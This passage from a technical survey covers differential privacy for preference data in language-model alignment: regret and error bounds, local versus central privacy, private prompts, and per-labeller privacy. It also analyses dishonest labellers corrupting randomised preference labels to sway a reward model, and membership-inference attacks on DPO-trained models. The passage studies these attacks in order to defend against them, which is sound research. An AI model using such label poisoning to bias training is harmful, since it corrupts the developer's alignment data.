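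Weng and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds when the developer fits a general model. The squared bias in the predictions is of order f² for corruption before randomisation and c(ε)²f² for corruption after it. The policy's gap in plain reward is of order

c(ε)·√(log|Π|/n) + f, or c(ε)·√(log|Π|/n) + c(ε)f,

respectively, and the factor for coverage and reward size multiplies both terms. Poor coverage therefore magnifies the bias too. With C = 25, coverage alone raises the biases of 0.02 and 0.08 to as much as 0.1 and 0.4.

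These bounds apply to Zhou and colleagues' SquareχPO algorithm, whose local version minimises squared error instead of log loss. Squared error limits the influence of any one label. Without privacy, if a model gives a label a probability of 1%, the log loss is 4.6, while the squared error in the probability is 0.98 and cannot exceed 1. The algorithm can be run without knowing f or the order in which the corruption happened.

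Zhou and colleagues' analysis gave weaker bias terms of √f and √(c(ε)f), or 0.14 and 0.29 in the example. Weng and colleagues improved the analysis without changing the algorithm. The new terms are the best possible, apart from the factor for coverage and reward size, because they match known lower bounds for estimating an average. An earlier paper, *On robustness and local differential privacy* (2022), proved a general lower bound that separates the error due to false data from the error due to local privacy.

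*A Unified Theoretical Analysis*, which appeared at about the same time as *SquareχPO*, found the same difference between the two orders with a stronger attacker, who sees the whole dataset before choosing which labels to change and can therefore target the most damaging comparisons. The bias terms are again proportional to f and c(ε)f with good coverage, and to √f and c(ε)√f without it, although Zhou and colleagues suspect that c(ε)√f can be improved. Weng and colleagues leave attackers of this kind as an open problem for general classes of policies.

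### What a dishonest labeller can do

In the local model the labeller's own device adds the randomness, so a dishonest labeller can alter the software to always report A, which is corruption after randomisation. After the developer's correction, every report counts as +c(ε) or −c(ε). An honest labeller who prefers A sometimes sends a report for B, so their contribution averages +1. The dishonest labeller contributes +c(ε) every time, which gives them as much influence as about four honest labellers at ε = 0.5 and about twenty at ε = 0.1. A labeller who lies about their preference but lets the device randomise the answer has no more influence than anyone else.

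The developer cannot identify individual altered reports, because the randomisation that protects honest labellers means an honest device could have sent any of them. Stronger privacy also gives each dishonest labeller more influence.

Randomised response limits the damage an attacker can do, because a report can only be A or B and so no single report can count for more than c(ε). *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) makes this point about local mechanisms in general. If a device instead added Laplace noise to a number, honest reports could take any value, so an attacker could send an enormous one without breaking the format.

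With a trusted collector, labellers submit their choices before the collector adds any noise. They can still lie, but they cannot skip the randomisation, and the collector has no flips to correct for. In the average above, making 2% of the labels false therefore causes a bias of 0.02 at any ε. To gain more influence per label, an attacker would have to interfere with the collector's systems, for example by changing the noise or the released model.

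## Learning online from comparisons

A developer who trains offline is limited to the responses that people happened to compare, whereas one who collects labels while the system is running can choose the next comparison to fill gaps in coverage. Choosing comparisons this way means showing users some poor responses, which count as regret. In the tabular case, privacy with a trusted collector adds to regret, while local privacy multiplies it. The same is true when people compare options from a fixed list. For the KL-penalised objective common in language-model training, a regret bound exists only for local privacy.

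### Duels with a trusted collector

In a dueling bandit, the learner has K options with unknown rewards. In each of T rounds, it shows a user two options, a and b, and observes only which one the user prefers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the user prefers a to b with probability σ(r_a − r_b). The round's regret is 2r\* − r_a − r_b, where r\* is the reward of the best option. Regret is zero only if the learner compares the best option with itself, and that comparison provides no information.

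*DP-Dueling* (Saha and Asi, 2024) gave the first differentially private algorithms for this problem. Their guarantee protects the label from a single round. If one user's answer changes, the probability of any sequence of later pairs changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The collector sees the raw labels, and the options are public. This is ordinary differential privacy. It doesn't need joint privacy's exemption for a user's own output, because the learner picks the pair before the user answers.

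The algorithm keeps a list of surviving options. It shows each survivor in turn against a randomly chosen survivor and records how often it wins. These win rates rank the options in the same order as their rewards. When one option's win rate is clearly below another's, the algorithm drops the weaker option and deletes comparisons against it from the other options' records, so the remaining win rates all refer to the same opponents. Once a single option is left, the algorithm shows it against itself in every remaining round. The win counts come from the same block-based private counters as in the tabular case. One label affects at most two counters, so the noise does not have to grow with K.

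Let Δ be the amount by which the best option's chance of beating a given option exceeds one half. After n duels, the sampling error in a win rate is about 1/√n and the counter noise adds about 1/(εn). Both are below Δ after roughly 1/Δ² + 1/(εΔ) duels. Each of those duels costs about Δ, so an inferior option contributes 1/Δ + 1/ε to regret. Adding up the inferior options gives a bound of order

Σ log(KT)/Δᵢ + K/ε.

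At ε = 0.5, an option with Δ = 0.1 takes about 100 duels because of sampling error and another 20 because of privacy. With Δ = 0.01, the numbers are 10,000 and 200.

Saha and Asi also proved a lower bound of order Σ log T/Δᵢ + K/ε. To derive the privacy term, K/ε, they take a problem with one clearly best option and change it so that another option wins three quarters of its duels. If the learner shows that option in fewer than 1/ε duels, the change affects fewer than 1/ε labels, and the probability of any behaviour shifts by a factor of at most e. The learner then cannot respond reliably to the change, so it has to show every option about 1/ε times.

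The upper and lower bounds match only up to logarithmic factors, which are large here. The privacy term in the proof is 128·log(KT)·(log T)^2.5/ε for each inferior option. With ten options, a million rounds and ε = 0.5, these terms add up to about 26 million, which is more than the algorithm could lose.

A second algorithm handles options with d features and a linear reward. In each phase it compares at most about d² well-chosen pairs, adds Laplace noise once to each pair's total and fits the weights to the noisy totals. Its regret is of order

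(d√T + d⁶/ε)/γ,

where γ is again the smallest slope of the logistic function. Saha and Asi describe privacy as almost free when T is much larger than d, but their formula requires far more rounds than that. The two terms are equal at T = d¹⁰/ε², which is 40 billion rounds for ten features at ε = 0.5. The true cost may be much lower, since the lower bound they cite for the privacy term is only of order d·log T/ε.

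### The same duels with randomised labels

Saha and Asi note that users could randomise their own labels instead. They expect a worse bound but do not derive one, though it follows from the elimination argument. With randomised response, the error in a win rate after n duels is about c(ε)/√n, so eliminating an option takes about c(ε)²/Δ² duels. For Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, this is about 1,670 duels, compared with 120 for the trusted collector. Regret becomes c(ε)²·Σ log(KT)/Δᵢ.

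The factor is c(ε)² when the gaps are fixed, but only c(ε) when the gaps are the worst possible for the learner. An option with a tiny gap adds little regret even if the learner never drops it. Regret is largest, of order c(ε)·√(KT), when the gaps are about c(ε)·√(K/T), just large enough for the learner to detect by the end.

Both factors come from the same slowdown. A randomised label carries at most 1/c(ε)² as much information as a raw one, so every stage of learning lasts about c(ε)² times as long. If regret without privacy is R(T), local privacy changes it to roughly

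c(ε)²·R(T/c(ε)²).

When R(T) is √T, this equals c(ε)·√T. When R(T) is log T, it is close to c(ε)²·log T. At ε = 0.5 and a million rounds, the value rises from 1,000 to 4,080 in the √T case and from 13.8 to 183 in the log T case. The larger multiple in the log T case does not mean the labels have lost more information.

No local method can avoid the factor c(ε) in the worst case. Each duel involves two options, so at least one option appears in no more than 2T/K duels. Randomisation divides the evidence from each duel by at least c(ε)². By the two-worlds argument from the tabular case, the learner can therefore miss an advantage of order c(ε)·√(K/T) and lose a total of order c(ε)·√(KT). Richard gives a corresponding best achievable rate of √(KT)/ε for ordinary bandits with numerical rewards and ε up to 1.

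With a trusted collector, worst-case regret is of order √(KT) + K/ε, ignoring logarithms. For K = 10 options, T = 1,000,000 rounds and ε = 0.5, with constants and logarithms set to one, the formulas give a regret of about 3,180 with a trusted collector and 12,900 with local privacy. So for preference labels in this simple problem, given enough rounds, privacy only adds a term to the regret when the collector is trusted, whereas local privacy multiplies the regret.

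### Exploring under a KL penalty

*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* includes prompts, which a fixed list of options lacks, and a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is missing from Saha and Asi's objective. In each round, a prompt arrives, the learner produces two responses, and the user's device randomises the label. Only the label is private, and the objective is the same penalised reward as in offline training.

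The learner records each report as +1 or −1 and fits its reward model to the reports by least squares, shrinking the model's predictions to allow for the flips.

It then forms two policies. The exploitation policy would be optimal if the fitted reward were correct. The exploration policy multiplies the exploitation policy's probabilities by e^(b(a)/λ), where b is an uncertainty bonus, and rescales them to sum to one. The bonus is large when reward models that fit the past labels differ on how a response compares with a typical exploitation response. The next user sees one response from each policy, because earlier work found that drawing both responses from the same policy can leave a gap that never closes.

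The resulting regret is of order

c(ε)²·e^(2B)·D·log(NT)/λ,

where B is the largest possible reward and N is the number of candidate reward models. D, a version of the eluder dimension, limits how often a new comparison can involve a reward difference that earlier comparisons left uncertain.

The penalised objective is curved near its maximum, so an error of size b lowers it by only about b²/λ. Because the bonus is proportional to c(ε), this reduction scales with c(ε)². The squared uncertainties add up to at most D over all rounds, which keeps the total reduction from growing like √T.

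The bound covers only the exploration policy, although every user also sees a response from the exploitation policy. Saha and Asi's regret counts both options.

Logarithmic regret also requires a strong enough penalty. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derived the threshold for K options with numerical rewards and no privacy in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*. Regret over T rounds is of order K·(log T)²/λ when the penalty λ is above √(K/T), and of order √(KT) when it is weaker. Their lower bounds match these rates up to logarithmic factors. For ten options and λ = 0.1, regret becomes logarithmic after about 1,000 rounds. If local privacy slows learning by a factor of c(ε)², this takes about 16,700 rounds at ε = 0.5.

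### Updating the policy directly

Weng and colleagues extend their offline approach to online learning with an algorithm called PrivXPO. Each user compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, and the user's device randomises the preference label. To update the policy, the learner applies the offline algorithm's maximum-likelihood correction for flipped labels to the standard DPO loss. It also adds a term that lowers the probability of reference responses already sampled, which pushes the policy towards untried responses.

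At the end, the algorithm returns the best policy it has produced. The gap of this policy under the penalised objective is of order

c(ε)·√(C·log(|Π|T)/T),

times factors for the size of the rewards and a logarithm. C is the coverability of the policy class Π, which is the coverage that the best possible data distribution could give to all its policies at once. In offline training, the corresponding factor depends on how well the reference policy covers the best policy.

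This bound contains c(ε) only to the first power, and the gap shrinks like 1/√T. The KL penalty gives the objective curvature that allows a faster rate, but the proof does not obtain it. Dividing the least-squares algorithm's regret bound by T gives an average gap of order c(ε)²/(λT). If the other factors are equal, this is smaller than the first bound once T exceeds about c(ε)²/λ², which is about 1,700 rounds for λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5. The power of c(ε) thus depends on the convergence rate that a proof establishes, even when the objective is the same.

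A small final gap does not imply low regret. PrivXPO always takes one of its two responses from the reference policy, so its regret would grow in proportion to T if regret counted both responses, as in a dueling bandit. Picking the best policy at the end requires the true rewards, which a developer would have to estimate from more labels.

Weng and colleagues give a version with squared error for data that include false labels. The bias from those labels is of the same order as in offline training.

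### Why large models are out of reach

*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF* tests only its offline algorithm, because the online one is computationally intractable for a large class of reward models. To compute the bonus for one response, the learner has to find, among all the reward models that fit the past labels, the two that differ most on that response. This is a hard optimisation problem when the reward model is a neural network, and the learner would have to solve it for every response the exploration policy might give.

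A learner without privacy constraints does not need the bonus. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves logarithmic regret for an algorithm that simply samples according to its current estimates. The KL penalty keeps each response's probability within a bounded ratio of its probability under the reference policy, so no response disappears from the data. However, the guarantee becomes very weak when the penalty is small. Ji and colleagues report that the bound contains an extra factor of e^(2/λ), which is almost 500 million at λ = 0.1.

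PrivXPO also avoids the bonus, and its loss is close to one developers already use. But its guarantee assumes the learner finds the exact minimum of the loss after every new label. That minimum is hard to find even once for a neural network, and a million labels would require a million training runs.

Saha and Asi's algorithm is fast for a short list of options. If the options form an infinite set and each is described by d features, the algorithm first replaces the set with a grid of up to about (3T)^d points, where T is the number of rounds. With ten features and a million rounds, the grid can have about 6 × 10⁶⁴ points.

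### Which bounds are missing

The table leaves out constants, logarithms in the lower bounds, and factors that depend on the size of the rewards.

| Result | Objective | Who sees the raw label | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Asi, K options | Plain reward, both options count | Trusted collector | Regret Σ log(KT)/Δᵢ + K/ε | Same order |
| Saha and Asi, d features | Plain reward, both options count | Trusted collector | Regret d√T + d⁶/ε | d√T and d/ε |
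| *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF* | Penalised reward, exploration policy only | Only the user | Regret c(ε)²·D·log(NT)/λ | Offline gap only |
| Weng and colleagues | Penalised reward, best policy found | Only the user | Gap c(ε)·√(C·log(\|Π\|T)/T) | Simpler problems only |

In all four results, the privacy guarantee covers one label and treats the options, or the prompts and responses, as public.

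There appears to be no regret bound designed for the penalised objective with a trusted collector, under either central or joint privacy. Zhang and colleagues studied central label privacy with a KL penalty, but only for fixed datasets. The closest online results concern numerical rewards without a penalty. *Near-Optimal Private Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2025), the source of information-weighted regression, covers rewards that follow a logistic function. Its regret bound under joint privacy adds the ε term to √T. For general function classes, the bounds of He and Zhou and of Attias and colleagues do not show the extra regret from privacy becoming negligible.

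These results transfer only partly to comparisons. Saha and Asi point out that a duel is a logistic bandit whose features are the difference between the two options' features, so methods for estimating the weights carry over. The regret bounds do not, because an ordinary bandit algorithm would look for the most one-sided duel, whereas a dueling algorithm has to find two good options.

The offline bounds suggest how well online learning could do with a trusted collector. For the penalised objective, the sampling term in the gap shrinks like 1/n and the central privacy term like 1/(ε²n²). If the same rates held in every online round, the sum of the sampling terms would grow like log T, while the sum of the privacy terms would stay bounded. Nobody has proved this for online learning, where each noisy estimate also affects which comparisons the learner collects next.

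There is also no local lower bound on penalised regret. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF* proves a local lower bound only for the offline gap, and Weng and colleagues rely on lower bounds for estimating an average and for a simpler bandit problem.

The two-worlds argument shows that some loss proportional to c(ε)² is unavoidable. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often and their rewards differ by a small Δ, but the learner does not know which is better. It needs about c(ε)²/Δ² randomised labels to find out, and until then it loses about Δ²/λ per round. The total loss is therefore of order c(ε)²/λ for any small Δ, a lower bound that does not grow with T. Ji and colleagues' lower bound grows with log T, but it applies to raw numerical rewards and has no privacy factor.

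For the penalised objective, only an upper bound supports the claim that local privacy multiplies the log T term. The algorithm with this bound is also centrally private at the same ε, so the bound also applies to a trusted collector, and no better bound appears to be known.

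## When the prompt is private as well as the label

Local privacy for preference labels has required fairly few extra records because each device had to hide only one bit. The developer knew the prompt and both responses, so it could match each noisy label to its comparison. If the device must also hide the text, the number of records needed may grow by a further factor of about d, the number of features in the reward model. With a trusted collector, hiding the text requires few additional records.

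### Whose prompt it is

Label privacy suits data in which the inputs are public and only the label is personal. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (2022) gives the example of online advertising, where anyone can see the product description but a click reveals a user's interests. Preference data have the same form when a developer writes the prompts, generates the responses and pays annotators to compare them, because the prompts then contain nothing about the annotators.

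Label privacy helps only if the text does not reveal the label. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) distinguishes tasks where the features fully determine the label from tasks where the outcome is uncertain, and recommends label privacy mainly for the second kind. If one response gets a sum wrong, anyone who reads the pair can guess which one the annotator chose, so randomising the label hides almost nothing. But if the responses take opposite sides on abortion, only the label reveals the annotator's view.

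The assumption that prompts are public fails when users compare answers to their own questions. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease, who asks about changing medication. The prompt doesn't include the user's name, but a reader could combine its details to identify the user, and the responses repeat some of those details. The user's choice between the two answers reveals much less than the question does.

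*Locally Private Estimation with Public Features* (2024) studies intermediate cases of local privacy, where some features are public and others private, and where users differ in which ones they want to protect.

A hosted chat service has to read a prompt to answer it, so a prompt can be hidden from the collector only in some systems. Local privacy for the whole record (the prompt, both responses and the label) makes sense if the model runs on the user's own device, or if someone other than the service's operator trains the reward model.

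### From one bit to d numbers

If local privacy covers the whole record, changing the prompt, the responses and the label together can change the probability of any report by a factor of at most e^ε. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, calculated how much local privacy reduces the effective sample size. In linear regression with public features and private outcomes, it falls from n to about nε². If each person holds a private vector of d numbers and the analyst wants the average vector, it falls to about nε²/d. Both results are for ε up to 1 and leave out constants.

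A reward model with private text loses the extra factor of d too. In *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016), the same three researchers studied logistic regression with d features, each +1 or −1, where both the features and the label are private. This is the Bradley–Terry model if the features are the differences between the two responses. They proved that no locally private method can guarantee a squared error in the weights below

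d²/(4n(e^ε − 1)²)

once n is large, whereas the error without privacy is of order d/n. Chowdhury and colleagues' lower bound for public features, d/((e^ε − 1)²n), has one factor of d fewer.

The best mechanism for randomising a vector shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose a device holds a vector v of length r. It reports a random point on a much larger sphere, drawn from the half facing v with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and from the other half otherwise. This applies randomised response to one bit, the choice of half. When there are many features, most of the report's length lies in directions unrelated to v. With 2,048 features, a random point on the facing half has on average less than 2% of its length in the direction of v. For the reports to average out to v, the sphere has to be large enough to make up for this and for the draws from the wrong half. At ε = 0.5, each report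 is about 230 times as long as v, and nearly all of it is noise.

Simpler noise does worse. Adding independent Laplace noise to each of the d numbers raises the squared error by another factor of d.

Duchi and Rogers (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity*, explain the loss in terms of information. A device can reveal only about ε bits about its record, or ε² bits if ε is below 1. If the d unknowns are independent, they have to share those bits. The effective sample size is therefore at most of order

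n·min(ε, ε², d)/d,

even if the server and the devices exchange messages over many rounds. The factor of √S that hiding the state added to regret in the tabular case has a similar origin.

A weak guarantee of ε = 4 removes almost all of the local model's disadvantage when only the label is private, but when the whole record is private, this formula requires an ε of about d, which gives no meaningful privacy.

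### Thirty-two thousand comparisons

The table shows the effective size of 32,000 records. The last row uses 2,048 features, the number in Cho and Sun's language-model experiment.

| What the device hides | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1,920 | 6,830 | 29,700 |
| Whole record, 10 features | 800 | 3,200 | 12,800 |
| Whole record, 100 features | 80 | 320 | 1,280 |
| Whole record, 2,048 features | 4 | 16 | 63 |

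The first row uses n/c(ε)², which is exact for evenly split comparisons. The other rows leave out constants that would probably make their values smaller. At ε = 0.5, randomising the labels leaves the same amount of information as 1,920 raw labels. Randomising whole records leaves the same amount as four raw records, which is far too few to estimate 2,048 weights. To match 32,000 raw records, the developer would need about 533,000 randomised labels or 262 million randomised records.

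The factor of d is a worst case that assumes the features vary independently. Duchi and Rogers describe the opposite extreme, in which a single hidden bit determines all d numbers. The device can then randomise just that bit, which removes the factor of d. Features taken from a language model overlap a good deal, so a developer might use public text to compress 2,048 features into ten. According to the table, that would raise the effective size at ε = 0.5 from 4 to 800, but the reward model could no longer learn any preference that depends on what the compression removed.

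Having a reward that depends on only a few features helps less, because the developer does not know in advance which ones matter. *The Right Complexity Measure in Locally Private Estimation* (2018) considers logistic models in which only one of the d features matters. Without privacy, the number of irrelevant features has little effect on accuracy. Under local privacy, the worst-case error in the predicted probabilities is at least of order √(d/(nε²)). This dependence on d may be avoidable when there are far more people than features. For the related problem of estimating an average vector with one non-zero entry, Duchi and Rogers use half the people to find the entry and the other half to estimate it, and for very large n the error no longer depends on d.

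### Noisy gradients or rewritten text

Hiding the features also makes training harder. The corrections for randomised labels work because the developer knows the exact features x and how often labels flip. If x is noisy too, the developer cannot compute the predicted preference probability for the true comparison. Duchi and colleagues note that there is no efficient standard method for fitting logistic and similar models to such data.

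They recommend randomising gradients instead. The server sends the current weights to a user's device, which calculates how the user's true record would change them. The device randomises this vector by the half-sphere method and returns it, and the server takes one training step. With enough users, the error shrinks at the best possible rate. However, each report is useful only for the model being trained at that moment. A developer with public prompts and randomised labels can later train a larger reward model on the same data, but noisy gradients do not allow this.

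Randomising the text would produce a reusable dataset, but text has too many possible values for randomised response. Even if there were only 1,000 possible prompts, a device at ε = 0.5 would report the true one 0.16% of the time. A label attached to the wrong prompt gives the reward model almost no useful information, even if the label is correct.

Practical systems try to replace a text with a similar one. *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (2025) found that one such system, DP-BART, produced text far from the original in both wording and meaning, even at large ε. Rewriting one sentence at a time might preserve more, but the ε values of the sentences add up. A comparison system with no formal guarantee kept the meaning better and gave only slightly weaker protection in tests.

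*Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) points out that the ε values such systems report are not always comparable, because some systems define ε for each token (a word or part of a word) and others for each sentence. If a system uses ε = 1 for each token, simple addition gives ε = 100 for a 100-token prompt.

Rewriting is especially likely to damage preference records because the label refers to a difference between two responses. If that difference is one wrong fact or a slightly rude tone, rewriting can remove it, and the label then no longer describes the pair.

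### Making only reward learning private

A trusted collector doesn't have to change any of this text. Cho and Sun let the collector read the true records, and they require the output to be (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to changes in one whole record. Their method adds noise only while training the reward model.

The collector freezes a pretrained language model and trains a single linear layer on its features. If each response's feature vector has norm at most L, the gradient from one record under the Bradley–Terry model has norm at most 2L, because it is the difference between two such vectors multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. At each training step, the collector computes the gradient for a randomly chosen record and adds Gaussian noise scaled to 2L.

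The collector then uses the private reward model to compute the best policy for the KL-penalised objective. For a language model, this would require summing over all possible responses, which is impractical, so the system instead draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest predicted reward.

Neither version reads the preference records again, so by post-processing the policy has the same ε and δ as the reward model, however many responses it generates. This holds only if the second stage uses no private data of its own. If the developer trained the policy on users' private prompts, the guarantee would no longer cover those prompts. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) deals with a setting where the policy has to be trained on private prompts. When training rewards a model for matching a verified answer, there is no reward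 model to protect, and the policy reads the private prompt each time it generates a response, so the noise has to go into the policy updates.

Cho and Sun avoid private policy updates because the gradient of log π(a) can become arbitrarily large as the probability of response a approaches zero. Private training has to shorten such gradients to a fixed maximum length, which biases the updates. Training both the reward model and the policy on private records would also require dividing either the records or the privacy budget between the two stages.

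The guarantee covers one record, so a user who rates many answers has weaker protection for the whole set.

### When the privacy term dominates

Cho and Sun's upper bound on the penalised gap, given earlier for offline training, is of order d/n + d/(n²ε²) when λ and coverage are fixed. The second term comes from privacy. For ε up to 1 and n larger than some multiple of d, they also proved that any central algorithm has a worst-case gap of at least order

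max{d/n, min[1/(nε), d/(n²ε²)]}.

The privacy part of the lower bound comes from two worlds that differ only in the best response to one rare type of prompt. Suppose this type appears in about one record in d, and the responses' rewards differ by c. Switching worlds changes about cn/d labels. A private algorithm cannot reliably detect fewer than about 1/ε changed labels, so it can miss a reward difference of about c = d/(nε). When c is small, the penalised objective loses about c² on those prompts. They appear 1/d of the time, so the average loss is about c²/d, or d/(n²ε²). When c is large, the loss on those prompts is only proportional to c, so the average loss is about c/d, or 1/(nε).

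Comparing the two bounds gives three ranges:

| Number of records | Larger term in the upper bound | Do the bounds match? |
|---|---|---|
| n above 1/ε² | Sampling error, d/n | Yes |
| n between d/ε and 1/ε² | Privacy, d/(n²ε²) | Yes |
| n below both d/ε and 1/ε² | Privacy, d/(n²ε²) | Not known to |

The middle range exists only if ε is below 1/d. With ten features and ε = 0.01, it runs from 1,000 to 10,000 records. With 2,048 features, ε would have to be below 0.0005 for the range to exist. At ε = 0.5, sampling error is larger than the error from privacy once there are more than four records, so these formulas imply that privacy adds little error in any realistic dataset.

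As in the offline comparison, that is too optimistic for a model with many features, because the bound treats coverage as a constant. The crossover from reward estimation, d·log(1/δ)/ε², is more realistic. For 2,048 features, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this crossover is about 94,000 records, so with 32,000 records the privacy noise would exceed the sampling error.

### How far apart the two models are

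In Cho and Sun's method, a trusted collector needs at most twice as much noise to protect a whole record as to protect only its label, regardless of the number of features. This is because changing the label moves the record's gradient by at most 2L, and replacing the whole record moves it by at most 4L.

In the example with 2,048 features and ε = 0.5, the crossover of 94,000 implies that central privacy reduces 32,000 records to an effective size of about 8,100, if the constants are one. Local privacy reduces them to 1,920 if only the labels are secret and to about four if the whole records are. A million records have an effective size of about 914,000 under central privacy, 60,000 under local label privacy and 122 under local privacy of the whole record. Realistic constants would lower the central figures, particularly the one for 32,000 records, but the gap between central and local privacy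 would still be far larger for whole records than for labels.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, found the same pattern without assuming a linear model. They assume only that the function being learned is smooth, which could include the probability that one response beats another. In the central model, protecting the features as well as the label increases the error by only a constant factor. In the local model, it makes the error fall more slowly as data is added. With five features and a function whose slope is bounded, the squared error shrinks like n^(−2/7) without privacy and also with locally private labels, but only like n^(−1/6) if the features are locally private too. Halving the error takes about 11 times as much data in the first two cases and 64 times as much in the third. For such functions, hiding whole records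 locally therefore multiplies the error by a factor that grows as the developer collects more data, instead of staying fixed.

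## One labeller who supplies many labels

Most of the bounds for preference data, including those of Chowdhury and colleagues for reward estimation, are for privacy guarantees that cover one label or one record at a time. But most labellers compare more than one pair, and many labels together can reveal far more than any single one. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give the example of investment advisers who judge a model's recommendations. A few hundred choices could show an adviser's strategy and how much risk they accept. Labeller-level privacy protects everything one person contributed, but it needs more noise than label privacy and reduces the trusted collector's advantage.

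### How many labels one person gives

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which came from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, and a long tail of annotators completed many more. The instructions asked annotators to talk to the model about something related to their values and to follow their own opinions instead of a fixed rubric.

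Surveys can collect even more from each person. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) trained language models on the World Values Survey, which has 290 items on subjects such as religion, politics and gender. Their guarantee covers one label, and they note that it weakens to nε for a respondent with n records. Their experiment used 94 questions, so ε = 1 per label would allow a total ε of 94 for someone who answered them all. They argue that the practical difference is limited because the records do not name the respondents. But removing names helps only if nobody can link one person's answers, and a labelling company that pays its annotators can often link them.

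### What attacks have recovered

Attacks on preference-trained models have mostly tested whether someone can tell that a particular record was in the training data. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) compared a model with its version from before preference training. For each record, they calculated the ratio of the preferred response's probability after training to its probability before, and subtracted the same ratio for the rejected response. A large difference suggests that the model trained on that record.

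They measured the attack's success by the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5. On questions and answers from Stack Exchange, the attack scored 0.93 against a seven-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. It scored only 0.52 against the same model trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model. Under PPO, the preference records affect the language model only through that reward model. The attack was on the final language model, so the low score for PPO does not show that the reward model would be safe to release.

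The risk also depended on the task. On film reviews, where the preferred response was the more positive one, the attack scored 0.56 against the same DPO model and 0.77 against a much smaller one. Feng and colleagues suggest that a large model learns a rule this simple without having to memorise examples. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026), privacy-aware training of a two-billion-parameter model lowered the overall score of the same attack, though not equally across types of preference data.

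These results show that a model can reveal which records it trained on. They don't show whether it can reveal who labelled them, because neither dataset had individual labellers to identify. The Stack Exchange preferences came from vote counts and the film preferences from sentiment. Qi and colleagues came closer to an attack on people by training a model on average survey answers from different regions. An attacker with the model's parameters could often tell which region a record came from. That exposes a group's views, but one person's answers have only a small effect on a regional average.

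### How per-label guarantees add up

Suppose a labeller compares 500 pairs of political answers and always prefers the conservative one. With randomised response at ε = 0.5, each report is true only 62% of the time, so no single report reveals much. But about 311 of the 500 reports will favour the conservative answer, compared with about 189 for someone with the opposite views. Each count has a standard deviation of only about 11, so anyone who can see all the reports can tell the two labellers apart.

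If the privacy losses from one person's 500 labels simply add up, a total of ε = 10 allows only ε = 0.02 per label. Then c(ε) is 100, and each randomised label carries 1/10,000 of the information in a raw one. All 500 together carry about a twentieth of the information in one raw label. The guarantee is still weak, because a total of ε = 10 lets an attacker's odds change by a factor of up to about 22,000.

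Simple addition assumes the worst case, in which every report misleads or informs in the same direction. In practice some reports make the truth look more likely and others less, so much of the evidence cancels. A standard result called advanced composition takes account of this. If each of k labels has privacy parameter ε₀, then apart from a failure probability δ the total is at most

ε₀·√(2k·ln(1/δ)) + kε₀·(e^(ε₀) − 1).

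With k = 500 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a total ε of 10 allows an ε₀ of about 0.066 per label. Each label then keeps about 1/900 of its information, so the 500 labels together carry about half as much information as one raw label.

Either way, the labeller would contribute more by reporting only one of the 500 labels, chosen at random. The table shows how many raw labels one person's contribution is worth when the comparisons are close.

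| What a person with 500 labels sends | Total ε = 1 | Total ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All labels, ε divided by simple addition | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| All labels, advanced composition | 0.008 | 0.54 |
| One random label with the full ε | 0.21 | 1.0 |

Under simple addition, doubling the number of labels halves the ε for each, which divides the information per label by four and so halves the total. Under advanced composition, the total information hardly changes as the number of labels grows.

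Repeated training can also add to the total ε. The method in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* randomises each label's effect on the model during training, so every further pass over the data adds another ε. Three passes at ε = 1 give a total of 3 for each label and, by simple addition, 1,500 for a person with 500 labels. If the device has already randomised the labels before training, further passes add nothing.

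### One randomised summary per person

A device that holds all of a person's labels can combine them before adding noise. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two responses. Each device could calculate this share from its 500 labels and send a single noisy number, using the full ε for that number.

A simple version adds enough noise to hide any share from 0 to 1. That wastes much of the data, because a share based on 500 labels is accurate to about 0.02, while the noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.4. *Rate Optimality and Phase Transition for User-Level Local Differential Privacy* (Kent, Berrett and Yu, 2024) analyses a better, two-stage method. Half of the people vote, by randomised response, on which narrow interval contains the true average. Each person in the other half moves their share into a slightly wider interval if it falls outside, then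 adds noise in proportion to that interval's width. When people supply more labels each, their shares are more accurate, so the interval can be narrower and the noise smaller.

If N people have m labels each, the interval's width shrinks roughly like 1/√m. The noise in the final average is then of order

1/(ε√(Nm)),

ignoring logarithms. This is the same order as Nm separate people would achieve with one label each at the same ε, even though the summary protects all m of a person's labels together. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with User-Level Local Differential Privacy*, reached the same rate with a similar method. They also proved that dividing ε among the labels, or sending one random label, does much worse when m is large. They extended the result to several kinds of model training, including methods that minimise a loss by following its gradient.

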